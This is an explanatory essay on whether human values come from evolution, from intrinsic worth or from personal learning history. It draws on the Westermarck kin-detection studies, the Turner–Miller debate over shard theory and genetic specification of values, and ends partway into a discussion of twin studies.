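# Whether human values are evolved, intrinsic or fragments of a personal history

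## Three ways to describe a person's values

A person's values are the things they care about in a lasting way, such as a friendship, a faith, fairness, a garden or a football club. They show in what the person chooses over the years, what brings them joy or grief, and what they will defend in an argument. People explain their values in three ways. Some say that natural selection produced them. Others say that certain things are valuable in themselves, and that caring about them needs little further explanation. Others say that a person's values are whatever their particular life happened to leave them with.

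These explanations come from different disciplines, and scholars have sometimes treated them as rivals. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Cognitive Science* contrasts two extreme positions from the twentieth century. The psychologist B. F. Skinner regarded moral rules as socially conditioned behaviour, and thought the right reinforcement could lead people to judge virtually anything morally right or wrong. The biologist E. O. Wilson thought evolutionary biology could account for nearly all of human morality. These positions conflict only if both men were answering the same question, and it is easy to answer different questions about a value without noticing.

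Suppose Mara took up the violin at six to please her father. As an adult, she plays for the sake of playing, and would go on even if nobody ever heard her. She also keeps her father's old violin, although a better one would cost her little. So she values at least two things, the playing and the old violin.

### Mara described three times

An evolutionary biologist would start with Mara's ancestors. Human children depend on adults for many years, and a child who cared about a parent's approval may have received more protection and teaching than one who did not. If so, and if children inherited the tendency, it would have spread. A similar explanation might apply to the pleasure people take in music. Selection could have spread a capacity, such as the capacity to grow attached to an activity that a parent approves of, and perhaps some leaning towards one sort of activity over another. Neither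 explanation is about violins in particular, which are only a few centuries old. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology* separates the same two claims about morality: that humans evolved to make moral judgements at all, and that evolved emotions influence the content of those judgements.

The intrinsic description starts from the playing itself. Suppose a friend asks Mara what is good about it, and she answers that it lets her make beautiful sounds. The friend then asks what is good about that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives a similar chain, in which helping people in need is good because it satisfies their needs, and satisfying their needs is good because it brings them pleasure. If each thing owes its goodness to the next, the chain has to end in something that "just is" good. Mara might end hers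 at the beauty of the sound or at the experience of making it. William Frankena's list of intrinsic goods, which the same entry reproduces, includes beauty, aesthetic experience, self-expression and experiences of achievement.

A psychologist of learning would ask what happened in Mara's childhood home. She played a tune, her father smiled, and the smile made her a little more likely to pick up the violin the next day. Shard theory, a recent account, similarly holds that past rewards build up a person's values piece by piece. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a notice from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), illustrates the theory with a friend's smile. The smile activates the brain's reward centre, and the brain then strengthens the thoughts that led up to it, such as the decision to tell a joke or to spend time with the friend. In the same way, years of her father's smiles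 would lead Mara to reach for her violin. That history would also explain why she cares about this violin but not an identical one in a shop.

These descriptions leave questions open, although each sounds complete on its own. The biologist hasn't explained why Mara plays the violin and her neighbour plays football, the psychologist hasn't explained why a father's smile should reward a child in the first place, and neither has said whether playing the violin is a good way to spend an evening.

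### What she values and what has worth

Mara values playing. This is a fact about her, and an observer could establish it by watching what she does with her free evenings and how she feels when an injury keeps her from practising. Whether playing is worth valuing is a separate question, because a thing's worth is how good it really is, whether or not anyone cares about it. People can value something of little worth, as when a man devotes twenty years to a grudge, or fail to value something of great worth.

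English blurs the line because it uses the same adjectives for both. "Visible" means "able to be seen", but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Theory* (2008) points out, "desirable" does not mean "able to be desired". It means something closer to "correctly desired". A survey can therefore show what people desire without showing whether any of it is desirable.

Some theorists doubt that there are facts about worth. The review *Subjective Values in Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* describes how economists of the Austrian school root value in individual preference and reject an objective value that everyone could share. The philosopher J. L. Mackie accepted that people talk about goodness as though it were independent of anyone's ends, but concluded that such talk is mistaken. If Mackie was right, Mara's values are unchanged. She still loves playing, and her love still has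 causes. We would only have to give up the further claim that her love responds to some real worth in playing. This is a good reason to distinguish "values" from "worth", because a theory of where values come from does not have to wait until philosophers have settled whether anything has worth.

An essay in Nautilus draws a similar distinction between two views of morality. From inside, people argue about justice and change their minds when somebody shows them a blind spot. Viewed "from the outside", morality is a set of phenomena with causes in evolution, psychology and society. Mara can look at her own playing either way, asking whether it deserves the hours or how she came to care so much about it. An answer to one question may bear on the other, but doesn't by itself answer it.

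### For its own sake or as a means

At six, Mara valued playing as a way to please her father. If he had preferred chess, she would presumably have asked for a chessboard. Philosophers call this instrumental value, and their usual example is money, which is good because it buys other things. Now she values playing for its own sake, so it has final value for her. Playing can have both kinds of value at once. If Mara starts to earn a little by playing at weddings, playing will help pay her rent, and she can still love it for its own sake.

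Both terms can describe either what a person values or what has worth. One can ask whether Mara treats playing the violin as an end, or whether playing deserves to be treated as one. The sentence "playing the violin is intrinsically valuable to Mara" can mean that she values playing for its own sake, or that she is right to.

Her father's violin is the harder case. She cares about it for its own sake, because it was his. She does not keep it as a means to good sound, since a better instrument would serve that purpose and she could easily afford one. She does not seem to keep it for its wood and varnish either, because she would not care about an exact copy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on value theory, many philosophers accept that a thing can be good other than as a means and still owe its goodness to its relation to something else. Some of them therefore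 prefer to call such goodness "final" and keep "intrinsic" for the worth a thing has through its internal properties alone.

Mara may value the violin partly as a means of remembering her father, but she seems to value it for itself too. A photograph could also remind her of him, yet she would hardly trade the violin for even a very good one. A rough but ordinary way to tell an end from a means is to ask whether the person would accept a substitute that serves the supposed purpose equally well.

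### One word for urges, ideals and worth

Researchers who study "value" are often studying different things. In neuroeconomics, which studies the brain mechanisms of choice, the word means a quantity attached to an option at the moment of decision. Sripada (2026), in *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making*, defines it as a single scale of subjective goodness or badness, on which a person can compare things as different as food, money, safety and leisure. In this sense, a sandwich has a higher value for Mara at noon than at half past twelve, after she has eaten.

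Social psychologists use the word for something far more stable. The 2024 paper *One and the same?* describes values as "abstract principles and goals in life". Shalom Schwartz's theory, the best known in that tradition, lists ten values, including security, achievement, tradition and benevolence. These ideals hold across situations, and people appeal to them when they have to justify what they do.

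Brosch and Sander (2013), in *Neurocognitive mechanisms underlying value-based decision-making*, tried to connect the two. In an experiment they report, participants rated how important they found forms of conduct such as "correcting injustice" or "respecting traditions", and how much they liked concrete activities such as eating an apple or playing tennis. The activities engaged the brain network that neuroeconomists associate with choice. The ideals produced more activity in the medial prefrontal cortex, a region that other studies link to thinking about oneself, and in the dorsal striatum. This is weak evidence for two separate kinds of value in the brain. Brosch and Sander knew of no other imaging study that linked ideals to the medial prefrontal cortex, and participants judged importance in one condition and liking in the other, which may explain part of the difference. Brosch and Sander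 also hypothesize that the two are connected, with lasting ideals helping to determine how much a person values each option in a particular choice.

Shard theorists use the word "values" most broadly. In the discussion beneath *Shard Theory*, an online overview of the theory, one contributor distinguishes four possible meanings of "human values": what all humans throughout history have cared about, the ethical consensus of some group, what a particular person would endorse aloud, and whatever inside a particular person does the valuing, whether or not the person approves. The contributor thinks shard theorists generally mean the last. A contributor sympathetic to the theory describes values as moment-to-moment influences on thought and action, and gives the example of a narrow aversion to taking COVID tests, which the writer developed after a positive result led to lonely isolation. By that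 standard, the urge to eat a donut on the kitchen counter is also a value, even for a dieter who would rather not have it.

The same contributor concedes that this breadth is "a real cost", and a critic in the discussion would rather speak of desires or preferences. The broad usage has some merit, because if one learning process produces both the pull of the donut and the love of music, a theory of that process needs a word that covers both. But it can also lead people to mistake evidence about cravings for evidence about commitments. An experiment that shows how reward makes people reach for sugar does not show how anyone came to care about justice, or how Mara came to care about the violin. If a value is something a person cares about lastingly, only Mara's devotion qualifies. It has lasted for decades, she approves of it, and it shapes her plans, while the pull of the donut ends once the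 donut is gone.

### Four questions about one value

Much of the apparent disagreement over Mara comes from running together four questions.

One way to describe a person's values is to explain where they came from, and there are at least two kinds of cause. Evolutionary causes explain why a capacity spread among the ancestors of people alive today, while causes within a person's life explain what triggered that capacity in them and shaped it. Biologists have long made this distinction for animal behaviour, often using Ernst Mayr's terms "ultimate" and "proximate". "Ultimate" misleadingly suggests that the evolutionary answer is the deeper one, or even the real one, and Mayr himself came to prefer "evolutionary".

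In 1963 Niko Tinbergen, one of the founders of the study of animal behaviour, divided the field into four questions. According to Macmillan's *Ethologists probed the causes of behavior*, a textbook chapter, they concern the mechanism behind a behaviour, the experiences an animal needs to develop it, its effect on survival and reproduction, and its history across related species. Different answers to "Why does a bird sing?" can all be correct, as another chapter, Macmillan's *45.1 Tinbergen's Questions*, notes. The bird sings because certain circuits in its brain are active, because it heard other birds when it was young, and because singing brought its ancestors mates. People commonly group mechanism and development as causes within a life and the other two as evolutionary causes. *Mayr and Tinbergen* (2020), a paper in *Biology and Philosophy*, calls it a misconception that Mayr's division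 fits so neatly onto Tinbergen's, so the pairing is best treated as a rough guide.

For Mara, the two sorts of cause are compatible. Her father's smiles, her lessons and her hours of practice are part of her own life, and evolution may well explain why a parent's smile can reward a child at all. Neither explanation can replace the other, because the evolutionary one would be the same for a child who had never seen a violin, and the one based on her lessons assumes a child who already cares about smiles.

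A value's function is what the caring does for the person who has it, or did for ancestors who had something like it. Function can differ from origin. In the textbook's example, a species' song may have evolved first to claim a territory and may now serve to attract mates. Similarly, Mara's playing once secured her father's attention, but today it may calm her after work or keep her in touch with friends. It can calm her even if she doesn't play *in order to* be calm, so a value's function is also distinct from whether she holds it as an end or a means.

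*How does the person hold it?* Mara could value the violin as a means or as an end, proudly or with embarrassment, firmly or so weakly that her attachment would not survive a month's interruption. Her history does not settle which. A brother could have had the same lessons and the same smiles but hold his playing quite differently, still playing only at family gatherings because it makes their father happy.

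*Is its object worth caring about?* Facts about the brother and sister's childhood cannot answer this directly. Answering it requires an argument about music, about what else Mara might do with her time, and perhaps about what is good *for* her, which can differ from what is good overall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intrinsic value gives the example of a villain whose good health is good for him, though one might well deny that his having it is a good thing.

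Whether the three descriptions conflict depends on how much their defenders claim. A biologist who says that selection spread a capacity for attachment and a psychologist who says that Mara became attached to the violin because her father smiled when she played can both be right. They contradict each other if the biologist says that genes fix what a person will come to love and the psychologist says that reward could have made Mara love anything. The intrinsic description can also compete with the other two. If someone says that Mara came to love playing because she discovered how good it is, they are proposing that discovery, rather than inheritance or reward, as the cause of her still playing.

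## What it means to say that a value evolved

A biologist who says that Mara's wish for her father's approval evolved could mean several things. The wish may be an adaptation, a trait that exists because it helped her ancestors reproduce. It may be a by-product, which spread only because it came with some other trait that helped them. The biologist may mean that people everywhere have the wish, or that it is innate, so that children have it without learning it. Or the biologist may mean that Mara learned the wish through a way of learning that evolved.

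Each claim needs its own evidence, because a trait can satisfy one and fail another. The ability to digest milk as an adult is an adaptation that selection favoured in populations that kept herds, but most of the world's adults lack it. People in every society value fire, but a gene for valuing fire isn't needed to explain this, since any child who has been cold and eaten a hot meal can learn it. Everyone's blood is red without any learning, but the colour is a by-product of haemoglobin, which selection favoured because it carries oxygen. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar proposal about morality, that people make moral judgements because they are intelligent and reflective, and that selection favoured intelligence for other reasons.

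The claim that someone learned a value through an evolved mechanism is the easiest to establish and the least informative. It is true of every learned value, even an interest in stamp collecting, because all learning depends on some ability that was not itself learned. The claim becomes informative only when a biologist also specifies what the mechanism responds to and what it leads people to care about.

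### The trouble with "innate"

The philosopher Paul Griffiths argued in 2002 that scientists should stop using the word "innate", for reasons Carruthers sets out in *Innateness in Mind*. People who call a trait innate tend to mean that it develops in much the same way in many environments, that all members of the species have it, and that it is an adaptation. Griffiths gave real examples of traits with only one or two of these features. He thought people group the features together because they picture each species as having an inner essence, which would make the traits that came from it fixed, universal and proper to the species. But biologists have found no single underlying property that all members of a species share. Griffiths worried that grouping the features together leads to bad inferences, as when someone shows that a trait is universal and concludes that nothing could change it.

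Carruthers agrees that biologists can do without the word "innate", but he thinks it is still useful in arguments about the mind, which have mostly been about what people learn. Richard Samuels had proposed that a mental trait is innate if psychology cannot explain how it arose. But brain damage can leave a man convinced that an impostor has replaced his wife, and psychology can't explain how he acquired that belief, which plainly isn't innate. Samuels therefore restricted his definition to normal development. Ritchie replied that depression is common among adolescents and often has no psychological explanation, yet nobody would call it innate.

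Carruthers adopts Ritchie's own definition, that "innate" means "not learned". Learning here means any process that extracts information from experience according to some set of rules. Taken literally, this definition also makes the brain-injured man's delusion innate. Ritchie replies that the case doesn't matter, because nobody ever wondered whether the man had learned his delusion. That reply is a little convenient, but the definition works well enough where the dispute is about learning. Carruthers then treats the features that Griffiths separated as evidence of innateness. A trait is more likely to be innate if it is universal, appears early in infancy and would have helped our ancestors, though none of these is what the word means.

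An innate trait can still change. Carruthers's example is the dislike of bitter tastes, which people don't have to learn but can lose. Many adults, for example, drink black coffee for pleasure.

### Why people don't value reproduction above all

Selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, but hardly anyone cares above all about leaving descendants. A man who valued having as many genetic children as possible would be eager to donate to a sperm bank. Many people want children, but they usually want a few to love and bring up, and some are happy to adopt.

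The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides said that organisms carry out their adaptations and do not pursue fitness, the biologist's term for reproductive success. An adaptation was useful to an organism's ancestors, and it keeps working the same way whether or not it is still useful. Cosmides and Tooby (2013) describe the mind as full of specialised problem-solving systems, each activated by certain cues. A cue is something an animal can detect that used to accompany something it could not detect. The tongue can detect sugar, for instance, but not how a meal will affect fitness. For people who lived on wild food, sweetness was a good sign of ripe fruit and energy, and those who liked it ate better. Their descendants inherited this liking and have it even when sweets make them ill.

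In his essay *Thou Art Godshatter*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about artificial intelligence, takes up the same puzzle. He asks why evolution did not produce creatures that care only about inclusive genetic fitness, a measure that counts the genes an organism passes on through its relatives as well as through its own children. He thinks such creatures are possible in principle. They would not need to enjoy food, because they would eat knowing that creatures that starve leave no descendants. They would give up sweets as soon as they became harmful, and would have no interest in sex with contraception.

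His answer is that animals learned from reward for millions of years before any of them could plan far ahead. A brain that can't foresee that fat eaten in autumn will help it survive the winter can still find fat delicious. Selection therefore spread brains that found reward in immediate things, such as food and sex, that tended to lead to offspring much later. When our ancestors began to plan, they planned how to get what they already found rewarding, which was a fairly small change. Replacing all those rewards with the single goal of fitness would have meant rebuilding the whole system at once, and selection can't do that. The goal would also have been useless to a creature that didn't know what promotes fitness, and nobody had the concept of natural selection until less than two centuries ago.

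In the essay's title, the god is natural selection and the fragments are human desires. Yudkowsky writes that selection's single criterion splintered into "a thousand shards of desire", including desires for sugar, status, sex and play. Shard theory instead uses "shard" for a tendency that reward builds up within one person's life.

The essay offers no experiments, and its list of evolved rewards, which includes discovering truths and arguing persuasively, goes well beyond what anyone has shown to be innate. But its examples of sweetness and contraception are enough to support its main point, that what causes a desire can differ from what the desire is for. A mother may love her daughter because such love helped her ancestors' genes to spread, but it doesn't follow that she loves her daughter *as a means* of spreading genes.

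Present-day birth rates are poor evidence about whether a value is an adaptation. A love of sweets could be an adaptation even if it now shortened the life of everyone who has it.

### Brothers and sisters

Supporters of evolutionary explanations often choose the avoidance of sibling incest as their best example. Shor (2015) recalls in *The Westermarck Hypothesis and the Israeli Kibbutzim* that Richard Dawkins wrote in 1983 that he usually resisted simple "selfish gene" explanations of human social behaviour but was reasonably confident about this one. Incest has a clear reproductive disadvantage. Most people carry some harmful genetic variants that do no damage in a single copy. Siblings often carry the same ones, so their child is more likely to inherit two copies and fall ill. But people can't see each other's genes, so any evolved way of avoiding sex with siblings has to depend on a cue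 to kinship.

In 1891 the Finnish scholar Edward Westermarck proposed that people who live closely together as young children develop an innate aversion to sex with each other. Such people are usually siblings, so childhood closeness serves as a cue to kinship. He believed that this aversion also gave rise to laws and customs against incest. If "innate" means "not learned", only the mechanism is innate, because a girl still has to learn from experience which boy to feel the aversion towards, although she would not describe it as learning.

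Ordinary families make a poor test because siblings grow up together and are also told that incest is wrong. Researchers therefore looked for unrelated people who had shared a childhood, and found them in Israel's collective settlements, the kibbutzim. Until the early 1980s, most kibbutzim raised children of the same age together in a communal house, where they ate, studied, bathed and slept. Joseph Shepher examined 2,769 married couples from 211 kibbutzim and found only 14 in which both partners came from the same peer group. But Hartung re-analysed the data in 1985 and found that this was close to the number expected given how many other partners were available. Marriage is also a crude measure of desire, since most people are attracted to far more people than they marry.

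Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed 60 people who had grown up in this system and asked them directly about attraction. More than half recalled strong or moderate attraction to at least one peer, and almost nobody recalled aversion. The interviewers did not ask how this compared with attraction to outsiders, so a shared childhood may still have weakened desire without removing it. Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel surveyed another 49 people, who rated their peers on a scale from −10 (strong disgust) to 10 (strong attraction). The men's ratings averaged −2.05 in one sample and −1.39 in another, with wide variation. The longer a man had lived with a female peer, the less she attracted him, as Westermarck would have predicted, but women were more attracted to male peers they had lived with longer.

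It is also unclear how free these young people were to pair off. Shepher claimed that parents welcomed marriages between peers. Shor, who is partly defending his own research, cites several observers from the 1950s and 1960s who reported that kibbutz society discouraged romance within the group. If they were right, disapproval could partly explain any lack of attraction.

In Taiwan, some families arranged such marriages by adopting a very young girl and raising her with the son she would later marry. Wolf (1970), in *Childhood Association and Sexual Attraction*, used household registration records to compare these wives with women who had married strangers, and found that the adopted wives had fewer children. Wolf later reconstructed more than 20,000 marriages and found that when the girl had joined the family early, fertility was 40 per cent lower than in marriages between strangers, and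 divorce was three times as likely. He also asked the neighbours and relatives of 551 women whether the women had had affairs. By their account, women who had married a childhood companion were more than twice as likely to have had one.

These wives had other reasons to be unhappy, since families often treated adopted daughters harshly and neighbours looked down on the marriages. But Cofnas (2020) reports in *Evolutionary Explanations and the Debunking of Moral Beliefs* that Wolf found no sign of sexual dissatisfaction when the husband was at least nine years older than his bride. Westermarck's hypothesis explains that exception more easily than low status or harsh treatment does, because the husband's early childhood was over before she arrived. Still, fertility and divorce are indirect measures, and Shor is right that they suggest reduced attraction rather than outright aversion.

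In *The architecture of human kin detection*, Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2007) made a more precise prediction about ordinary siblings. An older child can see their mother caring for a newborn, which is strong evidence that the baby is a sibling. A younger child cannot have seen their mother caring for an older sibling as a newborn, and has to rely on how long the two have lived together. If the brain uses both cues, years of living together should matter for people who lacked the better cue but matter little for those who had it.

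More than 600 people answered questionnaires. Some questionnaires asked how many favours they had done a sibling in the past month and how willing they would be to donate a kidney to that sibling. Others asked them to rate or rank their disgust at sexual contact with the sibling, or to rank 19 acts by moral wrongness, including two that involved incest between another brother and sister. The researchers did not observe any mothers, so they assumed that participants had the newborn cue if they had lived with the sibling since its birth and were certain that they shared a biological mother. The table gives the correlation between years together and each response, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

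| Response | Without the newborn cue | With the newborn cue |
|---|---|---|
| Helping the sibling | 0.41 | 0.05 |
| Disgust at sexual contact, ranked | 0.33 | −0.10 |
| Disgust at sexual contact, rated (men only) | 0.24 | −0.18 |
| Moral opposition to other people's sibling incest | 0.38 | −0.01 |

This is the pattern they expected, and people's beliefs about whether they were related do not seem to explain it. The number of years siblings had lived together predicted helping and sexual aversion even when participants thought the sibling was a step-sibling or adopted. Lieberman, Tooby and Cosmides (2003), in *Does morality have a biological basis*, had already found that years of living together predicted moral opposition to incest among people who were not genetically related.

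The moral result is the least secure part of the 2007 study. Its two correlations come from only 47 and 27 people, and the test of whether the newborn cue changed the effect of shared years was inconclusive. Moral opposition also rose with years spent living with an opposite-sex sibling, but not with a same-sex one, which makes sense if the system exists to prevent incest. *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion*, a later study with little data, found roughly the reverse. Overall, there is fairly good evidence for an evolved mechanism that uses childhood cues, but weaker evidence that it shapes moral judgement.

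### From aversion to taboo

Cofnas argues that even a genuine aversion would not explain the moral rule, because the two have different contents. Suppose Anna is averse to sex with her brother Ben because they grew up together. The taboo forbids everyone to have sex with a sibling, including siblings who first met as adults. Bernard Williams had pointed out this mismatch between childhood companions and siblings. Wolf, despite his findings in Taiwan, pointed out that an aversion concerns one's own conduct while a taboo concerns everybody's. Anna's lack of desire for Ben would therefore not explain why she cares what her neighbours do.

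People don't condemn everything that disgusts them, so disgust doesn't provide the link. Most people find eating pig brains disgusting but not wrong. In one experiment, Thalia Wheatley and Jonathan Haidt hypnotised participants to feel disgust at a particular word, then used the word in a story about a student who had done nothing wrong. The average rating of wrongness rose only from 2.7 to 14 out of 100.

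The kibbutz surveys are a harder problem for Westermarck. Lieberman and Lobel asked people to rank ten acts from most to least wrong. Sex between siblings ranked 3.76 on average. Sex between kibbutz classmates ranked 8.86, close to converting to another religion at 9.00, even though kibbutz children spent far more time with classmates than with siblings. People who had lived longer with their peers ranked sex between classmates as slightly more wrong, but the other survey, which asked for direct ratings, found no such effect.

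Cofnas suspects that people instead noticed that the children of close relatives tended to have poor health. William Durham looked at records of 60 cultures and found that in 20 of them people named this as a consequence of incest. A rule that began this way would have been about siblings from the start, and members of a small group would have had reason to enforce it, since they might all have to support a disabled child. The evidence is only suggestive, because a society could have had the taboo first and thought of this justification later.

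The best reply to Cofnas is that the aversion can influence a rule without simply turning into one. For a rule to last, people have to propose it, accept it and teach it to their children, and their feelings can influence them at each step. A ban on something that few people want to do is easy to accept. The mismatch between companions and siblings also matters less than it first appears. Neven Sesardic pointed out that Anna thinks of Ben as her brother, not as "someone I lived with as a child", and will explain her aversion to herself in those terms. Cofnas objects that the category "brother" may matter to people only because societies already have rules about brothers. Yet he grants that early humans could easily have recognised a mother and her offspring, and recognising two children of the same mother takes little more.

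Anna might come to care about her neighbours' conduct through what *Fitness Costs Predict Emotional, Moral, and Attitudinal Inbreeding Aversion* calls "egocentric empathy", reacting to other people's behaviour as if it were her own. Lieberman and colleagues' moral results fit this idea. But their participants had all grown up with the taboo, so at most the results show that personal aversion makes people hold the rule more strongly, not that it created the rule.

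This reply is closer to Cofnas's own view than it might seem. He accepts that biology influences morality through the desires of the people who make and enforce rules, and that rules which frustrate many people's desires are less stable. But he denies that biology determines a society's rules, and historical evidence supports him. Ordinary people in Roman Egypt married their siblings for at least two and a half centuries, and Zoroastrian religious authorities strongly encouraged such marriages.

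### What an evolutionary account tells us about a value

An evolutionary account can identify the cue that leads people to care about something and the benefit that caring once brought. Together, these can predict otherwise puzzling cases, such as an unhappy marriage between two unrelated people who grew up in the same home. The account may also help explain why some rules need more enforcement than others.

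We can infer much less about the content of a particular person's values from the fact that a mental capacity evolved than about the capacity itself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even if the capacity for moral judgement is an adaptation, people may reach some of their judgements by reasoning, much as they reach conclusions in physics. Someone may condemn slavery because of evolved sympathy, because they have understood that slavery is wrong, or both, and evidence that the capacity to judge evolved does not settle which. Philosophers also debate whether a belief's evolutionary origin should make us trust it less, and they call arguments that it should "debunking arguments".

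Knowing what a feeling did for our ancestors also isn't enough to determine how we should regard it now. Suppose Mara's parents adopted a newborn boy when she was four. She watched their mother feed him, grew up with him, and would give him a kidney without hesitation. If Lieberman and colleagues are right, her devotion comes from a system that selection favoured because it directed help towards genetic relatives, although her brother isn't one. A biologist could fairly say that the cues were misleading about his genes. But Mara has always known that he was adopted, and the biologist's explanation does not by itself give her any reason to love him less.

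## Whether genes can specify what a person values

It isn't hard to imagine how genes might build a brain that reacts to the sight of a mother feeding a baby, but it is harder to imagine how they could make anyone care about justice or fear death, which have no particular look, sound or smell. Alex Turner, an AI researcher who developed shard theory with Quintin Pope, argued in 2022 that genes cannot do this directly. Later that year the evolutionary psychologist Geoffrey Miller replied that evolutionary biology and twin research count against the theory.

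### Turner's argument

A climber whose foot slips will grip the rock harder before she has had time to think. The same climber may lie awake at night because one day she will no longer exist. Turner's argument, in his essay *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome*, concerns what keeps her awake, since only that fear requires the concept of death. It has five steps:

1. People learn concepts such as death.
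2. Learned concepts do not form at predictable places in the brain.
3. Genes could wire a fear directly to a concept only if its place were predictable.
4. So genes cannot wire a fear directly to the concept of death.
5. The same is true of many other things people care about, so genes do not directly fix those values.

Babies have no concept of death, and children get one from a dead pet, a funeral or a conversation. Turner also thinks that most connections in the cortex, the brain's outer layer, are random at birth and that experience arranges them, though he notes that his conclusion could hold even if this were wrong. If he is right about the cortex, the concept of death will be stored in different cells in different people. Even the broad area that handles language varies from person to person.

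Turner uses the case of people born blind to argue against the idea that genes could rely on concepts forming in roughly the same position relative to one another. The brains of people born blind develop a very different layout, so a circuit wired to the place where sighted people have the concept of a person would miss it in them, yet blind people care about others.

Turner thinks genes could wire some sensory signals to reward. The cells that carry signals out of the eye are in a predictable place, so genes could connect them to a circuit that responds to cute faces and produces reward. He thinks genes cannot do the same for thoughts about one's family, cheating on a partner or another person's status, because the place where the brain will come to represent these things is not predictable in advance.

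He grants that genes help to produce the whole adult brain, including every concept in it. He concludes only that they don't wire values to concepts directly, which still allows for a lot of indirect influence. If the climber dreads death because she has always hated pain and suffocation, her genes are part of the reason for that dread.

The third step is the weakest, because it may be possible to find a concept by what it responds to, even if its location can't be predicted. One critic imagined genes that encode a few rough pictures of trees and a process that later searches the brain for whichever cell responds most strongly to them. The critic didn't believe this happens, but the example shows that an unpredictable location does not by itself make a concept inaccessible to the genes.

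Turner at first gave less than a 4 per cent chance that selection had found some such workaround. He raised this to 8 per cent after a conversation with a colleague, then lowered it to 3. In October 2024 he raised it to 30 per cent because researchers had found a way to steer what an artificial neural network learns into a chosen part of the network. He doesn't know whether genes do anything similar in the cortex, but thinks it possible. The size of this last increase suggests that his argument had always depended heavily on which mechanisms people could think of.

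### Does selection need to find the concept?

Turner wrote that it seems intractable for the genome to "scan a human brain" and find the concept of death. Miller thought this misunderstood how selection works. If a genetic variant builds a slightly different heart that works better, its carriers leave more descendants and the variant spreads, without genes ever inspecting the finished heart. Miller argued that if genes had to scan whatever they build, selection could not have produced spines, retinas or antibodies either.

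Miller's reply doesn't answer Turner's argument, because it explains how a variant spreads over many generations once it exists, while Turner is asking what the variant would have to do inside one growing child. A spine develops in an embryo laid out much like any other, so each stage can depend on the one before, but children acquire the concept of death years after birth, by a different route in each family. Babies are born with a blink reflex, and we can imagine genes that build the circuit for it, but nobody is born with a fear of no longer existing. Selection could certainly favour people who have that fear, but this doesn't explain how their genes would help to produce it. Pope compared the difficulty to the limits that chemistry places on a cell, which help biologists work out how cells function and give no reason to doubt that they do.

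Antibodies are a more useful example than Miller made them. The body makes an enormous variety of antibodies, without a separate genetic design for each virus, and multiplies the cells whose antibodies happen to fit. This is how people become immune to viruses that none of their ancestors met. Miller can fairly say that selection has dealt with things that genes could not specify in advance. But it did so by producing a process that adapts during a person's life, which is the sort of indirect influence Turner allows.

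Miller's better point was that scientists understand little of how thousands of genes interact to build a finger, so their failure to imagine how genes might produce a fear of death is poor evidence that genes can't. He also objected that animals have many adaptations for avoiding death. Jumping spiders have extra eyes that face backwards and detect predators, and Miller was willing to say that these eyes encode a fear of death.

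Turner agreed that evolution has shaped people to be afraid when death seems likely, but he denied that genes specify a circuit that becomes active if, and only if, a person is thinking about death. By then he and Miller agreed on most of the facts. Miller observed that he was asking what a fear is for and how it evolved, while shard theorists were asking how it develops, which are separate questions on Tinbergen's list.

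They still disagreed about how much the success of evolutionary explanations shows. Miller thought that since animals reliably come to recognise predators, mates and offspring, the details of brain development can't be much of a constraint. Turner replied with an invented example. Suppose adult frogs learn that a certain undercurrent is dangerous, but a frog's senses can't detect any sign of it in advance. Selection might then be unable to give frogs an inborn fear of it. Biologists would study the many dangers that frogs do avoid, and would probably never notice the missing fear. The example is a fair warning that the evidence can hide such gaps, but because it is invented, it doesn't show how often they occur.

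Pope also argued that a brain must learn most of what it contains, because the human genome has only about 3 billion base pairs, the "letters" of DNA, while a brain has on the order of 100 trillion connections. A commenter objected that a short computer program can produce a very long output. Miller pointed out, following Cosmides and Tooby, that genes can also rely on regular features of the world, as a growing lung relies on air. The genome is too small to list every connection, but these figures don't show which values a short list of genetic instructions could reliably produce in a normal childhood.

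### Faces, snakes and moving shapes

Genes may be able to specify a concept indirectly, through a cue the senses can detect. Newly hatched chicks follow their mother, but they don't hatch with a concept of her. A contributor to the discussion beneath *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* explains that an inborn circuit in the chick responds to something like a large moving object that stays nearby. In a normal nest this is almost always a parent. During a short period after hatching, the chick learns what the object looks like in detail, and from then on it follows only that object. If a person or a glider is there during that period instead, the chick will follow that.

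The same contributor suggests that human attachments and attractions develop in a similar way. Babies may start with a crude ability to detect faces, which helps them pick out the people around them and then learn who they are. Lieberman and colleagues' kinship cues fit this pattern, since a brain can respond to a mother feeding a newborn without starting with the concept of a brother.

Fear of snakes may work even less directly. According to another contributor, recent research suggests that people have a tendency to notice things shaped like snakes and spiders, rather than the inborn fear of them that psychologists used to assume. Someone who pays more attention to snakes has more chances to learn to fear them. On this account, snakes have a special place in human psychology even though the fear is learned.

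Signals from inside the body may also help genes specify values. Animals found food and avoided harm before they had brains, so when brains evolved, the body already had ways of registering states such as hunger. Genes could make hunger unpleasant and leave the brain to learn which objects in the world relieve it. Turner found this plausible, but did not see how it would help genes produce love of one's family.

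Turner and Pope accept that genes can use sensory cues to influence what people learn, and Pope himself gives imprinting as an example. They dispute how much such cues can explain. When a commenter proposed that rough cues might pick out being cheated or another person's status, Turner asked what the cue for being cheated could be. A cheat may smile and keep his voice steady, and the victim may discover the fraud months later from a bank statement. Turner could not think of any cue that would be present often enough to explain why people care so much about punishing cheats.

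His challenge is reasonable, but it is weaker if the value can develop in stages. A toddler may get angry when she sees someone take her food, and later extend that anger to broken promises and false accounts. Her genes would then have helped start a value whose final content depended on what she learned.

### How researchers use twins

Miller's other evidence against shard theory was heritability, the share of the differences between people in one population that is associated with genetic differences. He argued that nearly every value researchers can measure reliably is moderately heritable, including political, religious and moral values, and that this is inconsistent with a theory that says people learn most of their values.

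Most of these figures come from studies of twins. Suppose researchers ask many pairs of twins how important respecting tradition is to them, and the answers correlate at 0.5 for identical twins and 0.3 for fraternal twins. Both kinds of twins usually grow up in the same home, but identical twins have almost the same DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genetic variants that differ between people. The higher correlation for identical twins therefore suggests that genes influence how much people value tradition.

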